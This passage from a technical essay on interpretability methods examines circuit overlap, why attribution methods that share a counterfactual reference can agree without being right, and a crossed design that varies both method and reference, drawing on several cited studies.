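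Méloux and colleagues found an average circuit overlap of 0.799 after paraphrasing, well above their bootstrap average, although Wu and colleagues cite them as evidence that paraphrasing changes circuits dramatically. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single sentences, while Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over a dataset, which can hide differences between individual prompts.

### Low overlap and different mechanisms

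Two circuits with few edges in common can still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying an earlier token. They varied the tokens by frequency band, meaning how common they were in the training data. The circuits differed in structure, but edges specific to one band also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, edges shared across most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits that worked equally well.

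Their search used exact patching, so errors in a gradient approximation can't explain the different structures. As a check, they trained small models to use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference. This is good evidence that low overlap alone doesn't show that the mechanisms differ, though they varied the input tokens and not the type of corruption.

But circuits with moderate overlap can also behave differently. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports an overlap of 0.46 between the circuits for two variants of an entity-binding task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On the second variant, the first variant's circuit had a faithfulness of 39%, compared with 93% for the second variant's own circuit. On the first variant, the second variant's circuit had a faithfulness of 96%, compared with 108% for the first variant's own circuit. Both drops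 were larger than the variation from bootstrap resampling.

Testing each circuit with the other reference is therefore more informative than overlap alone. Pomerants and colleagues did this with their four corruptions of the repeated segment in the protein model ESM-3:

- replacing every amino acid with a similar one,
- replacing half of them with dissimilar ones,
- shuffling the segment,
- masking it.

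Pomerants and colleagues found the smallest circuits when they corrupted the input by substituting similar amino acids. Most components of these circuits also appeared in the circuits found with other corruptions. Circuits from each corruption remained comparably faithful when tested with the others.

The neurons were also fairly stable. Searches with shuffled segments recovered 83% of the neurons found with similar amino acids, and 74% of those that matched biological concepts. Neuron selection also varied with the data. Across five samples, only 3,394 of the 9,461 neurons that appeared in any circuit appeared in at least four, so 83% is high by comparison. However, that figure is the share of one set found in the other, so extra neurons don't lower it as they would lower the Jaccard index.

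## What agreement between methods shows when they share one counterfactual

Researchers often calculate several attribution scores for the same model and trust a component more when every method ranks it highly. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 22 said that they almost always use several methods to explain a prediction. In *EEG-Xplain*, Ma and Wang (2026) use six methods to rank the recording channels in models that classify brain recordings, then average the rank correlations between all pairs of methods. They take a high average to imply "strong robustness of the results". In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) show three methods side by side for a random forest and let users judge the agreement by eye.

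The reasoning behind such comparisons goes like this:

1. Several methods rank a component highly.
2. They would be unlikely to coincide unless the component mattered.
3. Therefore, the component matters.

Methods that use the same corrupted prompt could agree that a component matters even if it doesn't, because their scores share the displacement, the metric and often some of the gradients. Concluding only that the component matters also leaves out what it matters for.

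### How a shared displacement creates agreement

Suppose two methods, A and B, score four components, P, Q, R and S. Each score is displacement times slope, and the two methods' slopes have a correlation of zero.

| Component | Slope in A | Slope in B | Displacement, name swap | Scores (A, B) | Displacement, unrelated names | Scores (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 27 | 27, 54 | 1 | 1, 2 |
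| Q | 2 | 1 | 9 | 18, 9 | 3 | 6, 3 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3, 3 | 9 | 9, 9 |
| S | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2, 2 | 27 | 54, 54 |

Both methods rank the components in the order P, Q, R, S with the name swap, and both reverse that order with unrelated names. The methods agree in each case because these invented displacements vary by a factor of 27 and the slopes by only a factor of 2.

To see how strong this effect can be in general, take logarithms of the sizes of the scores. For component $i$, write $D_i$ for the log of the displacement's size, and $S_i^A$ and $S_i^B$ for the logs of the two slopes' sizes:

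$$\log|\text{score}_i^A| = D_i + S_i^A \qquad \log|\text{score}_i^B| = D_i + S_i^B$$

Suppose that $D$, $S^A$ and $S^B$ are independent across components and that both log slopes have the variance $V(S)$. The two log scores then have only $D$ in common, so their covariance is $V(D)$. Each has a variance of $V(D) + V(S)$, which gives

$$\text{correlation} = \frac{V(D)}{V(D) + V(S)}$$

If the log displacements have three times the variance of the log slopes, the correlation is 0.75, and it comes entirely from the displacements. If the logs are also normally distributed, about half of the components in one method's top 10% are in the other's top 10%, compared with a tenth by chance.

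This is an illustration and not an estimate for any real model. It depends on several assumptions:

- **The two methods' slopes are unrelated.** In practice they come from the same model, so they usually have something in common. If the log slopes have a correlation of $\rho$, the correlation of the log scores rises to $(V(D) + \rho V(S))/(V(D) + V(S))$. With the same 3 to 1 ratio, an observed correlation of 0.9 would imply a $\rho$ of 0.6.
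- **Displacements are unrelated to slopes.** If components with large displacements tend to have small slopes, the shared displacement creates less agreement.
- **All components have the same units.** Rescaling a neuron changes $V(D)$ and $V(S)$ but not the scores. The split makes more sense for pixels, or for attention heads that all write to the residual stream. For a head's vector output, the slope here means the score divided by the length of the displacement.
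- **No score is zero**, since zero has no logarithm.

Methods that share a counterfactual also agree in part because they all give a score of zero to any activation that the corruption leaves unchanged. Suppose a corrupted prompt leaves 600 of 1,000 activations unchanged. If two methods picked their top 100 at random from the other 400, they would share 25 on average, compared with 10 if they picked from all 1,000.

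The agreement is still real for this comparison, because the exact activation-patching effect is also the displacement times a slope, namely the average slope as that one activation moves. But because the methods share the displacement, even a method with meaningless slopes would have a correlation of 0.75 with the exact effects in the illustration.

A useful control is therefore to rank components by the size of their displacement alone, without any gradient. In the illustration, this ranking would correlate at 0.87 with each method, more strongly than the methods correlate with each other. If something similar happened in a real model, agreement between the methods would be very weak evidence that their gradients were right.

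### Methods that share more than the displacement

Many pairs of methods also share part of the slope. For example, the gradient that EAP uses is one of the five that EAP-IG averages. Even if all five gradients were independent with equal variance, the two slopes would have a correlation of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45.

Some methods that look different are the same calculation on certain networks. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling the input doubles the output, so the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline then equals gradient times input. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, cite earlier proofs that two more methods give the same scores on such networks. One is the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output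 back through the layers in proportion to each input's contribution. The other is DeepLIFT with a zero baseline, which passes back differences from a reference. Agreement among all four on such a network therefore adds no evidence beyond what any one of them provides.

The same applies to some methods based on Shapley values. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes common situations where the two methods give identical explanations. Baseline Shapley averages over orders, as the Shapley–Shubik method does. For the earlier product $ab$ with a reference of $(0, 0)$, baseline Shapley and integrated gradients both give each feature 1. Two of the three methods that Kathirgamanathan and colleagues compare, TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP, estimate Shapley values. If they use the same reference data, their agreement mostly shows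 that KernelSHAP's sampling error is small.

A shared baseline can also be hard to notice. Gradient times input has an implicit baseline of zero, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* notes that zero is the long-term average in standardised climate data. On such data, gradient times input therefore has the same baseline as integrated gradients from the mean.

An invented example shows how much this dependence can weaken the argument. Suppose 50 of 1,000 components matter for a comparison, and each of two methods flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. If the methods err independently, both will flag about 32 components that matter and 10 that don't. But if the second method also flags half of the first method's false positives, both will flag about 48 components that don't matter, which is more than half of all the components they both flag.

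### Agreement as a check on the approximation

Agreement still has some value, because methods with the same reference often disagree. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) explain this disagreement in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* by showing that eight attribution methods all fit a linear function to the model around the input. The methods differ in where the function has to fit and in how they measure the fit.

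| Method | Where the linear function has to fit |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Very close to the input, in every direction |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) and C-LIME | A cloud of Gaussian noise around the input |
| Gradient times input | The end of the line from zero, next to the input |
| Integrated gradients | The whole line from zero to the input |
| Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP | Copies of the input with some features set to zero |

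For integrated gradients, the fit works as follows. Choose one slope vector $w$ that stays as close as possible to the gradient at every point on the line:

$$\min_w \int_0^1 \big\|\nabla M\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) - w\big\|^2 d\alpha$$

The best $w$ is the average gradient, and multiplying it by the displacement gives the integrated-gradients score. Han and colleagues use zero for $x'$, but the calculation is the same for any reference.

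*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) groups attribution patching and EAP with gradient times input, so the account also applies to internal components. Attribution patching fits a linear function near the clean or corrupted run.

If two methods fit different regions and still get similar slopes, the simplest explanation is that the model is nearly linear between the reference and the input. Agreement is therefore some evidence that the linear estimate works for this reference, but it isn't evidence about other references. For example, with the metric $\max(a, 2)$ at a clean value of 3, attribution patching, integrated gradients and exact patching all give 1 when the reference is 2. When the reference is 0, exact patching and integrated gradients still give 1, but attribution patching gives 3.

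Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least the distance between the model and the best linear function. So no linear explanation of a nonlinear model is accurate everywhere, even if many methods agree on it.

Agreement is even weaker evidence when the methods take their gradients at the same point. If an attention weight is saturated in the clean run, attribution patching and EAP both underestimate the importance of the keys and queries that determine it, so their scores agree. A researcher would need a gradient taken at another point, or an exact patch, to notice the error.

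### What the disagreement studies found

Krishna and colleagues made disagreement between methods a research topic. They interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom had often run into it. They then compared six methods on tabular, text and image data, using measures such as the share of top features that two methods have in common. In 86% of responses to a later survey, people either resolved disagreements with an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

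One of their results fits the displacement account well. They trained a small neural network on COMPAS, a dataset with seven features for each criminal defendant. The plain gradient and gradient times input use the same slope and differ only in the displacement, yet they disagreed strongly. Gradient times input and integrated gradients use different slopes but the same displacement if both take zero as the reference, and they agreed strongly. However, the slopes used by these last two methods may also have been similar because the network was so simple.

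On ImageNet photos, however, all pairs of gradient methods disagreed strongly on pixel scores, and integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001. Sharing a displacement was evidently not enough to make the methods agree, perhaps because pixel gradients in a deep network vary so much. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on the same kind of photos, but they scored larger patches, and both fit linear functions to masked images.

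Koenen and Wright argue that much of the disagreement between methods comes from what they measure rather than their quality. In one simulation, the outcome is $X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise, and $X_2$ averages 2. The plain gradient scores $X_2$ at about 1 in every case. Gradient times input scores it at about 2 on average, while integrated gradients from the mean should average about 0. All three scores are reasonable, so the differences between them are not evidence of a fault in the network or the methods.

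Sarpong and Commey propose as a principle that disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path, a distribution of perturbations, and a rule for what the model outputs when features are missing. They suggest checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, comparing their baselines and rules for missing features, and measuring each method's approximation error. A researcher should report a real disagreement only if all of this matches.

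Taken literally, the principle would compare only methods that rarely disagree, because two methods that shared everything on the list would be almost the same method. When two methods share a reference but measure different slopes, the difference shows that the model curves between the reference and the input. The principle is still right about the reference, because if one method uses a name swap and another uses the mean, a researcher can't tell whether their disagreement comes from the methods or from the references. Sharing a reference makes disagreement easier to interpret, though it also makes agreement weaker evidence.

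In Ma and Wang's results for one model, EEGMamba, low agreement with other methods correctly indicated a worse ranking. For healthy subjects, integrated gradients had an average rank correlation of only 0.29 with the other methods, while the other methods, apart from Grad-CAM, averaged 0.56 to 0.58. Integrated gradients was also worse at predicting the effect of masking one channel at a time, with a correlation of 0.53 compared with 0.79 to 0.91.

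High agreement also went with accuracy. For healthy subjects in another model, CBraMod, the five methods other than Grad-CAM each had a correlation of about 0.95 or more with the masking effects. Their consistency scores are only about 0.70, apparently because each score is an average that includes a negative correlation with Grad-CAM. Without Grad-CAM, the average correlation between the five works out to about 0.97.

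These results support using agreement between methods to check the ranking, at least for these models. They don't show that the ranking would hold with a different reference, because the consistency score compares methods without varying the replacement values. The masking test also uses a reference, since it replaces each channel with a mean. Picard and colleagues proved that, for linear models, the replacement value in such a test can determine which method does best.

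Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, reports an argument by Neely and colleagues that judging explanations by agreement assumes one of the methods is already close to ideal. For internal components, exact activation patching can serve as that method for a given reference and metric. Agreement with exact patching on a few dozen components is therefore better evidence than agreement among several gradient estimates.

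Even when most methods agree, they can be unsuited to the researcher's purpose. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) reports that simpler methods such as the plain gradient and LIME sometimes did better than SHAP and integrated gradients at practical tasks, including identifying features that a model relies on wrongly. On many other tasks, the simpler methods were no better than guessing. If SHAP and integrated gradients agree and the plain gradient differs, the plain gradient may still be the right choice for some questions.

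### What the component matters for

Even if the methods agree because their estimates are accurate, they measured the component's effect under only one counterfactual, so "the component matters" is too broad a conclusion. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend stating three things with any claim about a model's internals: the exact quantity that would answer the question, the interventions needed to measure it, and the set of explanations that the evidence can't tell apart. They conclude that ablating a circuit shows an effect under the chosen ablation, but does not yet show that the behaviour is located only in that circuit.

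Suppose several attribution methods give an attention head a high score when they use the name swap in the sentence about Mary and John. The head might carry the repeated name, the position where that name first appeared, or both, and any of these would explain the high score. Running more methods with the same swap wouldn't show which is right. A corrupted prompt that changes only the position would, as in Wang and colleagues' tests of the S-inhibition heads.

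Methods can also agree that a component doesn't matter when it does. With the name swap, they all give a score of zero to a component that only detects that some name is repeated.

When several methods rank a component highly against one reference, and do so more consistently than the displacement alone would explain, the linear estimate is probably good enough for that case, and replacing the component with its reference value would probably change the metric a lot. This agreement is not evidence about other references.

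### A crossed design

To find out whether a ranking depends on the method or the reference, a researcher has to vary both. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the methods could be exact patching, attribution patching, attribution patching with a second-order correction, and a version of integrated gradients. The references could be a name swap, a third name, three unrelated names, and the mean. With only 144 heads, exact patching is affordable. Each of the 16 combinations would rank the heads on several samples of prompts, and the researcher would report three averages:

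- **Agreement within a reference** compares different methods that use the same reference.
- **Agreement across references** compares one method's rankings under different references.
- **The resampling floor** compares rankings from the same method and reference on different samples of prompts.

Four methods and four references give 24 pairs for each of the first two averages. All comparisons should be between different samples, because two methods that scored the same prompts would share sampling noise, which alone could raise their agreement above the floor. The references should all apply to the same sentences, so that wording doesn't differ between them.

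A measure of agreement should compare how the methods rank components. On COMPAS, Koenen and Wright found high correlations between most methods when comparing one feature's scores across defendants, but much less agreement on how the features rank for a single defendant. In a linear model, changing the fixed baseline shifts a feature's scores by the same amount for every defendant, so the correlation across defendants stays the same.

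In the table below, "high" means close to the resampling floor and "low" means well below it.

| Within a reference | Across references | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The ranking holds for these methods and references |
| High | Low | The methods agree on each comparison, but the ranking depends on the reference |
| Low | High | Each method is stable, but they measure different things or some have consistent errors |
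| Low | Low | The methods and the references both change the ranking, so exact patching is needed to separate approximation errors from real differences |

If the floor is low, none of these interpretations is reliable, and the researcher needs more prompts before choosing one. With a floor of 0.60, agreement of 0.57 within a reference and 0.25 across references would be clear evidence that the ranking depends on the reference.

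High agreement on both counts is the strongest result, but it applies only to the references tested. For instance, a name swap and a third name both give a score of zero to every component that acts in the first clause. References can also be too similar for their agreement to be informative. If every displacement is twice as large under one reference as under another, attribution patching with the clean gradient must give the same ranking for both. Researchers should therefore report how strongly the displacements correlate between references.

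Counting how often a head reaches the top ten would not distinguish agreement across methods from agreement across references. A head that reaches the top ten with all four methods, but only under the name swap, scores 4 out of 16. A head that reaches it under all four references, but only with exact patching, gets the same score, even though it matters for all four comparisons rather than one and the approximate methods miss it.

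### Studies that come close

No published study appears to report all three averages, either for input features or for internal components. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) came closest in *Carefully choose the baseline*, applying two methods with each of four baselines. They trained a small network to estimate the global average temperature, with natural year-to-year variation removed, from a map of one year's temperatures. They then used integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, to explain the network's estimate of 15.4 °C for 2022.

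| Baseline | Network's output for the baseline | Difference to explain | Regions with the largest contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | About 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Tropics and mid-latitudes, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
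| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

The two methods gave almost identical maps for each baseline, but the maps differed a lot between baselines. The Himalayas were very important with the 1850–1880 baseline but not with the zero baseline, while the reverse was true of many regions in the deep tropics. A researcher who had used only the zero baseline could have taken the agreement between the methods as confirmation that the Himalayas hardly matter.

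The study also shows that the attributions depend on more than the displacement. The high latitudes warmed strongly after 1850–1880 but contributed little. The map for 2025 contained a strong El Niño pattern, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, but neither method highlighted it when 2025 was the baseline. The network had apparently learned to ignore temperature changes that are weak indicators of the long-term trend.

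This evidence is a limited test of the general argument because Mamalakis and colleagues explained only one prediction, compared the maps by eye and did not measure how much the maps would vary with resampling. They think the methods agreed because the network was simple and the task nearly linear. In an exactly linear model, the methods would have to agree with each other whichever baseline they shared.

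In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) tested a larger grid of four methods and six kinds of baseline on five tabular datasets. They measured how far a classifier's accuracy fell when they replaced the highest-ranked features with noise. Uniform-noise baselines and baselines as far as possible from the input often did no better than a random baseline. They didn't measure whether the methods agreed with one another. They also applied KernelSHAP to a different model from the other three methods, so its rankings wouldn't belong in a comparison of agreement.

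Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, varied the reference within one family of methods. They replaced patches of a flood-detection model's radar images and measured how its predicted probabilities changed. They tried five kinds of replacement, including a minimum value, a class average and shuffled pixels, and varied the size and shape of the patches. Some of the resulting maps contradicted each other. The two researchers looked for patterns that persisted across these changes, which tests robustness to the reference better than adding methods would.

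Mahale's median overlap of 4% between circuits comes from pairs that can differ in method, reference, sample, circuit size and other settings. Sorting the same circuits into pairs that share a reference and pairs that share a method, with circuit size held equal, could provide much of what the crossed design needs.

### When the counterfactual is well chosen

A researcher might object that a good counterfactual isn't arbitrary. If the question is why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", a name swap is a sensible comparison, and a black image or a vector of zeros would be irrelevant. Getting a different ranking with zeros wouldn't refute the name-swap result, because the two comparisons measure different things.

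A claim about one well-defined comparison can rest on one baseline, so researchers don't need to average over every possible baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues treat each baseline as a different scientific question. Sarpong and Commey say that dependence on the baseline is a fault only if the researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the scores as the only correct ones.

The reason to use the name swap as the reference is that it fits the question being asked. Agreement between methods is not further evidence for that choice, because the methods would agree just as well using a badly chosen reference if the model were nearly linear between the original input and that reference.

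A clear question often allows several good references. To study how the model finds the repeated name, a researcher could swap the names, introduce a third name or use three unrelated names. A crossed design would include all of these references. If a head ranks highly with only one of them, the researcher should say which one in any claim about that head.

Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that a single baseline should be enough for classification, because the classes already define the comparison. They recommend a baseline for which all classes are equally likely, but many baselines meet that condition, as with other rules based on a neutral output.

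The most useful next experiment depends on the claim. If the claim is that a head helps to explain the difference between two particular prompts, exact patching with those prompts tests it directly, and another gradient method would add little. If the claim is that the head is part of how the model identifies indirect objects in general, the extra computation should go to testing other suitable counterfactuals.
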